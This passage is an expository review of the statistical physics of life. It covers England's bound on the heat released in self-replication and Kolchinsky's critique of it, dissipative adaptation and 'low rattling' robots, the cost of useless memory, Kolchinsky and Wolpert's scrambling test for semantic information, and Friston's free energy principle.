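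## Dissipation, self-replication and adaptation, 2013 to 2024

The principles of minimum and maximum entropy production were attempts to predict the steady state of a whole system. Jeremy England, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, started from the narrower fact that the more heat a process releases, the less likely it is to run backwards. In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), he used this to estimate how much heat an organism has to release when it copies itself. A later version, published in a journal in 2013, became well known. England then argued that matter can become adapted to its surroundings without reproducing.

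### Heat and irreversibility

Suppose a molecule in water flips between two shapes, x and y, and that x has more energy by 3kT, where kT is the typical thermal energy of the surroundings at temperature T. At equilibrium the molecule spends e³, or about 20, times as long in y as in x. But it flips from x to y exactly as often as from y to x, because there are no net flows at equilibrium. A molecule in x must therefore be 20 times as likely to flip in the next instant as a molecule in y. The flip from x to y releases the 3kT into the water as heat. For any step that releases heat Q,

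P(x→y) / P(y→x) = e^(Q/kT).

Physicists call this local detailed balance. The ratio grows exponentially with the heat released, so a step that releases 10kT is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. Gavin Crooks showed that a similar relation holds between a whole path under an outside driving force and the reversed path under the reversed drive. The relation fixes only the ratio, so a step that is 20 times as likely as its reverse might happen every microsecond or once in a million years.

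An enormous number of different arrangements of atoms count as a bacterium. England imagined showing a microbiologist every possible arrangement of the atoms in a flask and asking how many healthy *E. coli* each one contained. All the arrangements with one bacterium make up macrostate I, and all those with two make up macrostate II. The microbiologist's judgement therefore takes the place of a physical definition of a self or a copy.

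Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, goes through the next step in detail. Each history that leads from I to II produces some total entropy s, in units of k, which includes both the heat and the change in the system's own entropy. Local detailed balance implies that the average of e^(−s) over these histories equals the probability of going back from II to I divided by the probability of going from I to II. An average of exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average, so

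average s ≥ ln [π(I→II) / π(II→I)],

where π is the probability of the transition in a given time. If half the histories produce 2 units of entropy and half produce 10, the average is 6. The average of e^(−s) is 0.068, so the transition is about 15 times as likely as its reverse, and the inequality guarantees only 2.7 units. When the histories differ more widely, the guaranteed amount can be too low by many orders of magnitude.

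The mathematical physicist David Ruelle checked this part of the argument in *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015). He derived the inequality from deterministic mechanics instead of random motion, assuming that each macrostate consists of long-lived states that settle quickly compared with the time the transition takes. He considered the physical ideas serious and wrote that the biological discussion deserved further scrutiny.

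### England's bound on self-replication

Suppose each replicator makes a copy of itself at rate g, and reverts at rate δ to the exact ingredients that went into it. In a short time τ, one replicator becomes two with probability gτ, and the new one reverts with probability δτ. The times cancel when these go into the inequality, which leaves

entropy produced per copy ≥ ln(g/δ).

If a replicator copies itself a million times as fast as it reverts, each act of copying must produce at least 13.8 units of entropy. The minimum is higher if copying is faster or reversion is slower.

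England's simplest example was an RNA molecule, made by Tracey Lincoln and Gerald Joyce, that doubled in about an hour. It forms when two pieces join and release pyrophosphate. RNA has a half-life of about four years in water, roughly 35,000 times the doubling time. From the natural logarithm of that ratio, 10.5, England calculated a minimum heat of 7 kilocalories per mole (the arithmetic gives a little over 6 at room temperature). The reaction releases about 10, so the molecule seemed to operate close to the limit. DNA lasts about 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16 kilocalories per mole. That is more than the reaction releases, so England concluded that thermodynamics prohibits DNA from copying itself this fast by the same reaction. He connected this with the older idea that RNA came before DNA in the origin of life.

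The bound is harder to estimate for *E. coli*, because nobody has seen two bacteria turn back into one bacterium and its food. England instead used an event he thought was likelier, in which water breaks every peptide bond in a cell (the links that hold its proteins together). He assumed 1.6 billion bonds, a half-life of 600 years for each, and 20 minutes between divisions. The other bacterium is very unlikely to stop growing for 20 minutes while its neighbour disintegrates, so England argued that the easiest way back to one newborn cell is for this bacterium to divide as well and for one of its daughters to disintegrate. The two disintegrations put the minimum heat at about 75kT per bond, and he allowed up to 10kT more for the entropy lost when loose ingredients become a cell. A real *E. coli* releases about 220kT per bond, which is less than three times the total, and England took this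 as a sign that the organism is remarkably well adapted.

Brown and Sivak (2019), in *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines*, rearrange the bound to give a maximum growth rate of δ multiplied by e raised to the entropy produced per copy. On this reading, more dissipation allows faster growth but does not cause it. A replicator that produces 20 units of entropy per copy may grow up to 485 million times as fast as it reverts, but it would also satisfy the bound if it barely grew and wasted most of its fuel.

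### Kolchinsky's objection

England's derivation follows one replicator as it becomes two. Kolchinsky asked what happens when n replicators become n + 1. Let σ be the entropy that it takes to make one replicator from its ingredients, which depends on the chemistry and not on how many replicators there are. The total entropy produced is then σ − ln(n + 1), because each new molecule adds less entropy to a solution that already contains many identical ones. The chance that one of the n replicators makes a copy in time τ is ngτ. The chance that one of the n + 1 reverts is (n + 1)δτ. The inequality becomes

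σ − ln(n + 1) ≥ ln [ng / (n + 1)δ],

and the terms in n + 1 cancel to leave

σ ≥ ln(g/δ) + ln n.

The right-hand side grows without limit as the population grows, but σ does not. If ln(g/δ) is 10.5, the value for RNA, and σ is 20, the inequality holds for a thousand molecules but fails above about 13,000. A test tube can easily hold a million billion. So no replicator with a finite σ can have fixed per-molecule rates of both copying and reversion.

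Kolchinsky reaches the same conclusion by comparing one replicator with none. If a replicator can revert to its ingredients without help, the ingredients can also form a replicator without help, at some rate γ. Local detailed balance relates γ to δ in the same way as it relates g to δ, and together these relations require g to be no larger than γ. But a self-replicator by definition forms much faster when a copy is present, so g must be much larger than γ.

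A small chemical system shows the conflict. A molecule X can turn an ingredient A into another X, and in the reverse reaction two X molecules meet and one becomes A again. X can also turn into A by itself, and A into X. Both pairs of reactions convert the same A into the same X, so the ratio of forward to backward flow must be the same in both. Suppose copying makes 1,000 molecules of X a second and its reverse destroys one. If X also decays by itself at 100 a second, A must turn into X by itself at 100,000 a second. Almost all new X molecules then form without copying, so X is no longer a self-replicator. If decay by itself is negligible, X remains a self-replicator, but nearly all reversion to A requires two X molecules to meet. The rate of that reaction rises with the square of the population, so δ is no longer a fixed rate per molecule.

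Real replicators often die at a fixed rate per head, which is possible because they decay into waste rather than back into their ingredients. Water breaks RNA into pieces that lack the energy-rich phosphates its ingredients carried. The reverse of copying is a different reaction, in which pyrophosphate attacks the molecule and restores those phosphates. England used the rate at which water breaks RNA and assumed that the reverse of copying is slower, but Kolchinsky points out that it need not be. With enough pyrophosphate, experimenters have seen the reverse reaction remove a nucleotide in about a minute, roughly two million times as fast as England's estimate for water. The comparison between RNA and DNA fails for the same reason, because DNA's resistance to water is little guide to how readily the copying reaction runs backwards.

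If δ is instead the rate of ordinary death, the bound holds for *E. coli* but is too low to be very informative. About one bacterium in 2,000 dies per generation, so a division must produce at least 7.6 units of entropy. England estimated in 2013 that it actually produces 330 billion. Even splitting a single molecule of ATP, the cell's main chemical fuel, produces about 20 units, which is more than the minimum for a whole division.

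The general inequality between irreversibility and dissipation still holds. Kolchinsky uses it throughout, and it applies to any two macrostates, living or not. It also applies to a dividing bacterium, provided π(II→I) is the probability that a cell turns back into food and oxygen. That probability is undoubtedly tiny, but England's figure of 75kT per bond depends on its being even smaller than the probability that every peptide bond breaks. Nobody can observe either event, so his evidence that *E. coli* is close to a thermodynamic optimum depends on a guess about which is less likely.

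### Dissipative adaptation

England's second proposal concerned matter that need not replicate. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, asked which of two possible outcomes, II or III, a system is more likely to reach from the same start. If both outcomes are single states with the same energy, one can write local detailed balance for each and divide:

π(I→II) / π(I→III) = [π(II→I) / π(III→I)] × e^((Q_II − Q_III)/kT).

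The reverse probabilities are those for the drive running backwards. If they are equal for two outcomes, the one reached by releasing more heat is more likely, by a factor of 148 when the difference is 5kT. The full version, for collections of states, adds a term that favours disordered outcomes and another that makes outcomes less likely when the heat released varies more. The proposal therefore favours dissipation that a system achieves reliably, which distinguishes it from maximum entropy production.

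An undriven system can release heat only by losing its own energy, but a driven one can also absorb work from the drive and release that as heat. How much work it absorbs depends on its arrangement, just as regular pushes move a swing furthest when they match its natural rhythm. Perunov and colleagues argued that a system which keeps changing at random will sometimes pass through an arrangement that matches the drive, absorb enough work to cross an energy barrier, and then release that energy as heat, which makes it hard to return. After many such steps, its structure should show signs of the drive that produced it. They called this adaptation, and suggested that many well-adapted structures may never have had parents. England gave the idea its usual name, dissipative adaptation, in a 2015 article.

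Their simplest model is a particle that hops among three states in a row, all with the same energy and with equal barriers between them. Without a drive, a particle in the middle is equally likely to go left or right. The drive raises and lowers the energy of the left-hand state and the barrier in front of it together. The particle therefore always has the same height to climb when it leaves the left-hand state, but it can enter more easily when the barrier is lower. With barriers of 10kT and a swing of 5kT up and down, a particle in the middle hops left about 27 times as often as right, averaged over the cycle. It nearly always hops left when the left-hand state is at its lowest energy, releasing about 5kT, while a hop to the right releases nothing.

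### The comparison between paths

Perunov and colleagues admit that they contrived this model to keep the two return probabilities equal. Suppose someone lowers the right-hand barrier from 10kT to 6kT. Hops to the right become 55 times as frequent, so at first the particle is twice as likely to go right as left, although it releases no heat that way. This does not violate local detailed balance, because the lower barrier also makes the return from the right 55 times as frequent. (For that reason the particle will still collect on the left if it has long enough.)

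Critics dispute this step. Local detailed balance compares a path with its own reverse, while dissipative adaptation requires a comparison between different forward paths. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, an introduction sympathetic to England, credits an anonymous referee with the point that a path that absorbs work need not be more likely than other paths from the same starting state. Perunov and colleagues knew that their equation contains the reverse probabilities, and that anyone who knew them all could simulate the system instead. They expected that among the many outcomes equally easy to reach and to leave, the likely ones would be those with reliably high dissipation. That is true, but it is of little use for a real system unless differences in accessibility are small compared with differences in dissipation. Some accounts omit this condition. Brown and Sivak,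 for example, write that England's results imply that systems are more likely to take paths with higher dissipation.

In *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, Baiesi and Maes (2017) separate the two influences by splitting each rate into two factors. If a system jumps from one state to another 20 times a second and back 5 times a second, the ratio of the rates, 4, determines the entropy produced by a jump. Their geometric mean, 10, measures how readily the system moves between the two states in either direction. If both rates increase tenfold, so does the geometric mean, but each jump produces the same entropy as before. Comparing the rates of two possible jumps involves both factors, and heat determines only the ratio.

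They mainly argued against a related belief, that living processes work better the more they dissipate. One of their counterexamples is kinesin, a protein that runs on ATP and hauls cargo along filaments in the cell in 8-nanometre steps. They took a model that other researchers had fitted to experiments, set the load at about four fifths of what would stall the motor, and raised the ATP concentration from 1 to 10 millimolar. Dissipation rose throughout, but efficiency, the share of the fuel's energy that goes into pulling the load, peaked at about 3.5 millimolar and then fell. Efficiency is not an ideal measure here, because any energy a motor dissipates is energy it has not used to pull.

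Baiesi and Maes's second counterexample, a standard model of a chemical clock, avoids that difficulty. The amounts of two substances rise and fall in a cycle, and the more regular the cycles, the better the clock. Baiesi and Maes multiplied the rates of one reaction and its reverse by the same number, which they varied from 0.6 to 1.2. The clock dissipated less as the number went up, and it was most regular at 0.84. It was less regular both at 0.68, where it dissipated more, and at 1.2, where it dissipated less. A third counterexample, a model of how senses adapt to a changing stimulus, also performs worse in some conditions when it dissipates more. All three counterexamples are models, and none tests which structures form under a drive. But they show that one can't infer that a system works better because it dissipates more, and one would need that inference to treat dissipative adaptation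 as an explanation of biological function.

### Low rattling

A small change to the three-state model reverses its result. If the barriers stay fixed at 10kT and the drive moves only the energy of the left-hand state, up and down by 5kT, a particle in the middle enters that state no more often than it would without the drive. A particle already there escapes 27 times as often, because it can jump out when its energy is high. The drive does work on the particle only while it is in the left-hand state, and the particle releases that work as heat when it leaves. Dissipation therefore carries the particle into the other two states, where it spends most of its time and absorbs no work.

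In simulations, some systems adapted to absorb more work and others to absorb less. Perunov and colleagues described early results from a toy chemical mixture driven by a regular oscillating force. The mixture developed a resonance, and the frequency of the force determined where the resonance appeared. They compared this with an experiment in which silver nanorods assembled under coloured light into structures that resonated with that colour. Tal Kachman, Jeremy Owen and England published a study of the toy chemistry in 2017. According to Marsh, they also found a case in which absorbed work drove irreversible changes that left the system less able to absorb work. A structure matched to the drive may therefore absorb it unusually well or avoid it, and the general argument does not predict which.

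In *Low rattling*, Chvykov, Berrueta and colleagues (2021), including England, then proposed a different quantity. They started from the behaviour of small particles in a fluid that is hotter in some places than others. The particles jiggle harder where it is hot, so they leave the hot places sooner and gather where it is cold. If they diffuse four times as fast in one region as in another, their density there is a quarter as high. Chvykov and colleagues suggested that the arrangements of a driven system behave similarly. Arrangements that respond to the drive with violent, disorderly movement soon turn into others, while those that respond in an orderly way last.

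To measure this, they start the system in an arrangement q, record its movements over a short time, and calculate the covariance matrix C of those movements, which describes how widely they vary and how they vary together. The rattling is

R(q) = ½ ln det C(q),

and the prediction is that over a long time the system is in arrangement q with a probability proportional to e^(−γR), where γ is a number of order one that depends on the system. If γ is 1, an arrangement whose rattling is lower by 5 is about 150 times as likely. Rattling measures disorder and not energy use. A large movement that repeats exactly may dissipate a great deal and still add nothing to it.

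The group tested the prediction on small robots, each with a middle section and two arms that motors move through a fixed sequence. The arms do not touch the floor, so a robot by itself stays in place, but several robots inside a ring push each other about. Three robots that all ran the same two-second sequence spent most of their time in a few regular "dances", with occasional disorderly spells between them. In a simulation of the three robots, over 99 per cent of the probability was in 0.1 per cent of the arrangements they could reach. In a simulation of 15 robots, average rattling fell after a random start, and groups of three or four danced together for several cycles before breaking up.

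A further experiment tested whether the dances depend on the drive. The researchers chose two slightly different arm sequences and found that each produced its own set of dances, with little overlap. They then switched between the sequences at random. An arrangement has low rattling under this mixture only if it has low rattling under both sequences, so the theory predicted that only the dances common to both would remain. This is what happened, and the theory also predicted how often each arrangement would appear.

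A system will not necessarily be found in the arrangements it is slow to leave, because the time it spends in an arrangement also depends on how often it arrives there, which rattling does not measure. In Landauer's example of the two valleys, the probabilities differed although the local conditions were identical. Chvykov and colleagues accept that no local measurement can give the probabilities in general, but they claim that in a sufficiently complicated and disorderly system, differences in how often it arrives at each arrangement mostly average out. This held approximately in a random network of 1,000 states. They say that one can construct exceptions, and that the rule may fail when arrangements also differ in energy by a comparable amount. Most molecules have such energy differences, unlike the robots on their flat floor.

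Rattling, unlike the surprisal of the water bath, is measured separately from the outcome. The researchers measured rattling over short runs and occupancy over long ones, and the two might not have matched. The robots therefore optimise by description, at least approximately. They also undergo selection of the kind Ashby described, since they keep leaving the arrangements that rattle and stay longer in those that don't, although nothing is copied and no rival group of robots dies out. They do not optimise by regulation, because each motor follows its fixed sequence whatever the other robots are doing. If someone pulled a robot out of a dance, no mechanism would detect the change or correct it, and the group would jostle about until it happened to fall into a dance again.

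## Information a system needs in order to persist, 2012 to 2023

The robots in the ring settled into repeating patterns of movement without detecting anything, but a bacterium that swims towards sugar would often starve if it couldn't detect it. In 2012 physicists worked out how much energy a system dissipates by holding information it can't use, and in 2018 others proposed a way to measure how much information a system needs to persist.

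The mutual information between two things is the average amount by which learning the state of one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero when they are independent, and one bit (0.69 in the natural units used for entropy) when learning the state of one reveals which of two equally likely states the other is in.

### The cost of useless memory

*The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) describes a system, such as a molecule in warm water, that responds to a randomly changing signal. In each time step, the signal first changes from xₜ to xₜ₊₁ and does work on the molecule, which stays in state sₜ. The molecule then relaxes into a new state and gives off heat. Its memory, I_mem, is the mutual information between sₜ and the present signal, xₜ. Its predictive power, I_pred, is the mutual information between sₜ and the next signal, xₜ₊₁.

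The molecule's free energy is its average energy minus kT times H(s|x), the uncertainty about its state that remains when the signal is known. When the signal changes, the work done equals the rise in average energy. Subtracting the rise in free energy from the work therefore cancels the energy terms and leaves the work dissipated during the change:

W_diss = kT [H(sₜ|xₜ₊₁) − H(sₜ|xₜ)] = kT (I_mem − I_pred).

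Still and colleagues call the difference between memory and predictive power "nostalgia". Relaxation can only add to the dissipation, so the total is at least kT times the accumulated nostalgia.

For example, the signal might have two values and the molecule two shapes, one matching each value. The wrong shape has 10kT more energy than the matching one, so after each change in the signal the molecule nearly always relaxes into the matching shape.

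| How often the signal changes | Nostalgia per step, times kT | Actual dissipation per step |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| One step in ten, at random | 0.33 kT | 1 kT |
| Every other step on average, at random | 0.69 kT | 5 kT |
| Every step | 0 | 10 kT |

In the last row, the molecule's state predicts the next signal perfectly, because that signal is always the opposite of the one the molecule matches. This row also has the most dissipation. Useless memory guarantees some dissipation, but dissipation can also occur when prediction is perfect.

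Still and colleagues conclude that any system with memory must be predictive to operate with the greatest possible energetic efficiency. The conclusion depends on both memory and maximum efficiency. A molecule whose two shapes always had the same energy would not respond to a signal, so it would remember nothing and dissipate nothing. Like a boulder, it would be efficient without predicting anything.

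An organism also has to gain something from the efficiency. Still and colleagues suggest that efficient organisms have a competitive advantage, citing molecular motors that convert nearly all of their fuel's energy into work when close to stalling. But one bit of nostalgia wastes only 0.69kT, about a thirtieth of the 20kT or so released by splitting one molecule of ATP. Natural selection might favour eliminating this waste in a molecular machine that constantly repeats the same step. The energy saved could hardly explain why a bird remembers where it hid its seeds, since finding them benefits the bird vastly more than the energy it saves by forgetting something else.

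The derivation also assumes that the system does not affect the signal, but a bacterium eats the sugar it senses. *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017) points out that the bound on total dissipation also requires the system to lose free energy when it relaxes. A sensor that burns fuel while it responds does not necessarily lose free energy.

Some later work nevertheless connects persistence with prediction. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) combines the bound with England's proposal and argues that a sufficiently efficient system must encode a compressed, predictive representation of its environment. However, England's argument favours histories that dissipate work reliably and gives no reason to expect efficiency. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) claims that selection for persistence strongly favours predictive models, but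 only among systems that persist by active regulation. It excludes systems that last because they are stable, like the boulder, or because they replicate quickly, like a microbe that outbreeds its losses, so the conclusion does not follow from persistence alone.

The bound also does not distinguish important predictions from trivial ones. A bird that could predict how every leaf will move would have great predictive power but might still starve. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) makes this point about the thermodynamic work in general, and draws on a theory published in 2018 for the missing criterion.

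### The scrambling test

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) proposed counting only the information a system needs to keep existing. They call this semantic information, as opposed to syntactic information, which is any correlation at all. To find it, they break the correlations between a system and its environment, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the system fares worse.

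Let p(x, y) be the joint distribution of the system's state x and the environment's state y at the start. The scrambled version is p(x)p(y). It contains the same systems and the same environments in the same proportions, but pairs them at random. Both versions then run under the same dynamics for a time τ. A viability function V measures how well the system is keeping itself in existence at the end, and the value of the information is

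ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled).

For example, a forager might have food at one of two sites, with equal probability, and time to visit only one. Its internal state indicates the right site. It survives with probability 0.9 if it goes to the right site and 0.1 if it goes to the wrong one. With survival probability as the viability function, V is 0.9. After scrambling, the internal state is right half the time, so V is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The value of the information is the difference between the two, 0.4.

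A forager whose internal state is right only three times in four survives with probability 0.7. Scrambling that state lowers the probability to 0.5, so the forager's information is worth 0.2. A forager that reads its internal state backwards and always goes to the wrong site survives with probability 0.1. Scrambling raises that to 0.5, so its information is worth −0.4. Kolchinsky and Wolpert welcome negative values because they want a theory in which a system can be mistaken. Unlike Friston's account, the scrambling test doesn't require interpreting the internal state as a belief about the food.

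The forager's internal state might also record a thousand bits about the pattern of the clouds, and the value of the information does not show which bits matter. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore also scramble the information partially, by merging some states of the environment so that the system can no longer tell them apart. They look for the partial scrambling that preserves the least information with no loss of viability. For this forager, it preserves only the location of the food, so the amount of semantic information is one bit.

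Their model has five locations in a row. The agent starts in the middle, knows where the food is, and can eat food up to one step away. It holds log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information about the food's location, but it can reach food at any of the three middle locations immediately, so it doesn't need to distinguish them. Merging them leaves 1.37 bits. An agent that walks away from the food has the same 1.37 bits, but the information has negative value for it.

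A positive value therefore shows that the information helps, but not that the system uses it as well as it could. The value is positive for the forager that is right three times in four, even if it could easily have done better.

### Rocks, hurricanes and flames

Kolchinsky and Wolpert apply the test informally to a rock, a hurricane and a bird. Rocks swapped between fields crumble no faster over the next year, so a rock's information about its field is worth almost nothing. A hurricane needs a constant supply of energy, but if it is moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air, it will be much the same an hour later, so its information is also worth little. By contrast, a bird that has hidden food for the winter may die if it is moved to a different forest.

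A candle flame resembles the hurricane, since lit candles go on burning if someone swaps them between rooms full of air. Some systems can therefore persist, and even keep themselves far from equilibrium, without using information about their surroundings. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, accept that this may be true of hurricanes, and argue that using semantic information helps set living things apart. Kolchinsky and Wolpert had suggested that a high level of semantic information is necessary for life, though perhaps not sufficient.

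The flame's result, however, depends on which surroundings one includes. Suppose half the candles are lit, in jars with a steady supply of air, and half are unlit, in jars of nitrogen. An hour later, half of all the candles will be burning. Pairing candles and jars at random would leave only a quarter of the candles both lit and in air, so the fraction burning after an hour would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. If viability is the probability of burning, the correlation between candles and jars adds 0.25 to viability, and one bit of it contributes to that gain. The flame has no sensor, and the correlation exists only because flames go out in nitrogen. A positive result on the scrambling test can therefore mean that a system responds to its surroundings, or merely that it can't exist in some of them.

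### A forager with a noisy sensor

The bird's information is already stored when the test begins, but a bacterium mostly gathers information as it goes and would sense the sugar again if someone moved it. For such cases Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble the transfer entropy, which measures how much the environment's present state helps predict the system's next state when the system's own present state is already known.

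Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues used this version in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (2023). Their simulated forager moves at constant speed across a square with food scattered at random, and burns fuel as it moves. When it detects food, which it can do from up to 4 units away, it turns and heads straight for it. It collects any food within 1 unit. Viability is the forager's expected lifetime.

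The simulations scrambled the information by adding a random error to the direction in which the forager turned. At noise level η, the error is equally likely to be any angle up to 180η degrees either way, and each detection transfers log₂(1/η) bits. The simulations covered 200 noise levels, with 10,000 foragers at each.

Lifetime hardly changed until the error reached about 14 degrees, then fell steeply. This threshold follows from geometry, because a forager that sets out towards food at distance R passes within its collecting radius r of the food if the sine of its error is no more than r/R. With r/R = 1/4, the largest safe error is 14.5 degrees, which corresponds to η = 0.08 and 3.6 bits per detection. A perfect sensor would transfer unlimited information, since an exact direction has infinitely many digits, but the forager can lose all but 3.6 bits of it with almost no loss of lifetime.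 By their formula, a forager with no sense of direction lives for about 0.83 of the time that a full tank lasts. With a good sensor, it lives for about 15 times as long as a full tank lasts, judging by the length of the simulations.

The threshold stayed the same when Sowinski and colleagues changed the forager's speed, used the median lifetime instead of the mean, or had the forager wander randomly between detections. This is expected from the geometry, because neither speed nor fuel consumption affects whether a straight path passes close enough to the food. The study therefore shows that the method gives a sensible answer where one can calculate the answer independently, but not how much of their information real animals could lose.

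It also exposes a problem with the exact definition. Even when noise is below the threshold, a forager with a small error travels a little further to each meal, so its lifetime falls slightly. Since Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition allows no loss of viability, every bit would count as semantic. In practice, someone has to decide how small a loss to ignore. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024), which simulates a bacterium swimming towards nutrients, includes such a tolerance in its measure. The bacterium needed only three receptors to get all the relevant information in the poorest environment, and four in two richer ones. A talk summarised in *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026) concludes from such models that a bacterium can survive as well as possible without maximising mutual information.

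Larger systems are harder to test, because the number of possible scramblings grows very quickly. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) applies the framework to an imaginary planet whose daisies regulate its temperature, but leaves out the scrambling because it is computationally infeasible. It measures the correlation between the daisies and the planet, which can't show that the daisies need that correlation.

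### When information is worth exactly what it measures

In one special case, the value of information to a growing population equals the amount of information. Suppose each year is wet or dry with equal probability, and a plant makes two kinds of seed. Each kind yields four seeds in its own type of year and none in the other. A plant that makes half of each doubles its numbers every year. If a reliable cue reveals what the year will be, the plant can make only the right kind and quadruple its numbers. The cue provides one bit of information and adds one doubling a year. If the cue is right three times in four, the best mixture is three to one in favour of the seed suited to the predicted weather. The long-run gain is then 0.19 doublings a year, which equals the mutual information between the cue and the weather.

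Bartlett and colleagues treat the fitness value of information as a special kind of semantic information. They propose an experiment in which simple self-copying molecules grow in a flow reactor under changing light, where weak and strong light favour different molecules. The mixture left over from one period could serve as a memory of it. If successive periods resemble each other, this memory should raise production in proportion to the mutual information between them. The benefit goes to the population, and no single molecule needs to detect anything or correct its own state.

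### The choices behind a measurement

Kolchinsky and Wolpert used the negative of the system's entropy, V = Σ p(x) log p(x), as their main viability function. They chose it over survival probability because it applies to any physical system and connects with the thermodynamic costs of information. Entropy also sets an upper limit on the probability of survival. If a system has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, is viable in only 2¹⁰ of them, and has an entropy of 55 bits, its probability of being viable is at most about (100 − 55)/(100 − 10), or one half.

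Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that low entropy does not guarantee survival. A mouse frozen solid has lower entropy than a living one. Information that mice use to stay out of a freezer therefore has positive value if viability is measured as survival, but can have negative value if it is measured as negative entropy. The value also depends on modelling choices. In the five-location model, the information is worth 22.1 bits of viability because Kolchinsky and Wolpert gave the dead state an internal entropy of 100 bits, and doubling that figure would roughly double the value. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) lists other possible measures of viability, including the work a system expends and its stock of a resource such as carbon or phosphorus.

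The value of information also depends on the time span. The bird's memory of its food is worth nothing over the next minute, a great deal over a winter, and nothing over a century, because the bird will be dead by then with or without it. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) notes the same strict dependence on the chosen moment in a medical application.

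The measured value of the information also depends on the starting distribution. If the two-site forager's food is at the first site nine times in ten, scrambling lowers its probability of survival only from 0.9 to 0.756, so the information is worth 0.144 instead of 0.4. Even 0.144 is an overestimate, because a forager with no information that always went to the first site would survive with probability 0.82. The scrambled forager does worse because it still acts on an internal state that has become random.

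Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest making such choices less subjective by searching for the distribution, time span and boundary that give the highest value. This search might also locate agents automatically. For the candles, it would select the mixture of air and nitrogen, where the flame's information has a value of 0.25, over the rooms full of air, where the value is zero. The scientist would be doing the maximising, as in Dewar's later version of maximum entropy production.

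Accounts of the theory differ on where viability comes from. Sowinski, Kolchinsky and colleagues say the system itself defines it, whereas an observer imposes a utility function. According to the 2018 paper, the scientist determines viability from outside, though it might in principle be derived from the system's dynamics. In the simulation, the forager dies when its fuel reaches zero because its programmers wrote that rule. For a real animal, the biologist must decide which states count as alive before the test can begin, as Ashby did with his mouse.

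## The free energy principle's argument from steady states, 2006 to 2019

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed using probability to determine which states are good for an organism, a choice that Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave to the biologist. A fish is nearly always in water, so being on a riverbank is an improbable state for it, and improbable states are usually bad for it. On this view, an organism stays alive by keeping its surprisal (the improbability of its state) low.

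### From the brain to every "thing"

Friston first applied the free energy principle to the brain. *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle* restates the version he proposed with Kilner and Harrison in 2006, in which the brain encodes an approximate probability distribution over the causes of its sensations. These causes can be as simple as heat on the skin or as abstract as social rank. The surprisal of a sensation is usually too hard to compute, so Friston suggested that the brain instead lowers the variational free energy, which is an upper bound on surprisal.

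There are two ways to lower free energy. The doctor lowered it to 1.71 by revising her estimate of an infection, which was as low as revision alone could take it. But if she treats the patient and the next reading is normal, which has a probability of 0.82, the free energy can fall to 0.20. Friston identified revising the estimate with perception and changing the readings with action.

By 2010 he was presenting this as a unified theory of the brain, meant to explain how organisms keep their bodies in order, how brains perceive and learn, and how animals choose what to do. Researchers had treated these three problems separately, according to *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning*. The first problem gave organisms a reason to solve the other two, since an organism that let its surprisal rise would soon die.

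Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, describe this early argument as intuitive and heuristic. They date a second, more mathematical phase from Friston's work with the physicist Ping Ao, which restated the argument in terms of random motion. Friston had previously reasoned that systems which do not minimise free energy cannot exist, so organisms must minimise it. In *Life as we know it* (2013), he called that reasoning "somewhat tautological" and claimed instead that any system that exists will appear to minimise free energy, provided it is ergodic and has a statistical boundary called a Markov blanket. *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (Friston, 2019) extended the claim to every "thing" distinguishable from its surroundings, from small particles to planets.

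Both the scope of the claim and the kind of optimisation it described changed. A brain optimises by regulating itself when it adjusts its estimates and moves its body to correct an unusual sensation. A system that will "appear to" minimise something can be described as optimising, but it may have no mechanism for doing so.

### The ergodic argument

Friston and Ao (2011), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, explain why persistence should involve surprisal. They imagine many copies of an organism, each a point in the space of the organism's possible states. For the organism to remain the same kind of organism, the cloud of points has to keep its shape. Body temperature, for example, stays within certain limits, and a copy that crosses them usually dies.

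They also assume that the organism is ergodic. Over a long time, a single organism then spends the same share of its time in each region as the share of copies found there at any moment. Its long-run average surprisal therefore equals the average over the whole cloud, which is the cloud's entropy:

(1/T) ∫ ℑ(x(t)) dt → −∫ p*(x) ln p*(x) dx as T grows,

where ℑ is the surprisal. For the water bath whose temperature has a standard deviation of one degree, the average is 1.42. If the temperature wandered five times as widely, it would be 3.03. An organism that keeps to a narrow range of states thus has a low average surprisal.

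Random fluctuations alone would spread a system's states without limit, so something must push the states back as fast as the fluctuations scatter them. Friston and Ao say that action does this, and conclude that an organism's actions must minimise the entropy of its states.

The argument does not support so strong a conclusion. A cloud keeps its shape if its entropy stays constant at any finite value, which need not be the lowest available. Someone who alternates between saunas and snow has a wider range of skin temperatures than someone who stays in bed, and both can live to ninety. Friston conceded in 2013 that minimum entropy is "clearly not the whole story", since a petrified stone also has low entropy but does not act on its environment.

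Surprisal also depends on which density is used to compute it. If someone resets the bath's thermostat from 37 °C to 40 °C, the bath's average surprisal rises to 5.92 under the old density but is still 1.42 under the new one. Average surprisal equals entropy, as in the equation above, only when it is computed from the system's own density, and under its own density a dried fish on a shelf has low average surprisal. We can call the dried fish's state surprising only if we keep using the density of living fish, and then average surprisal equals entropy only for fish that already live as fish do.

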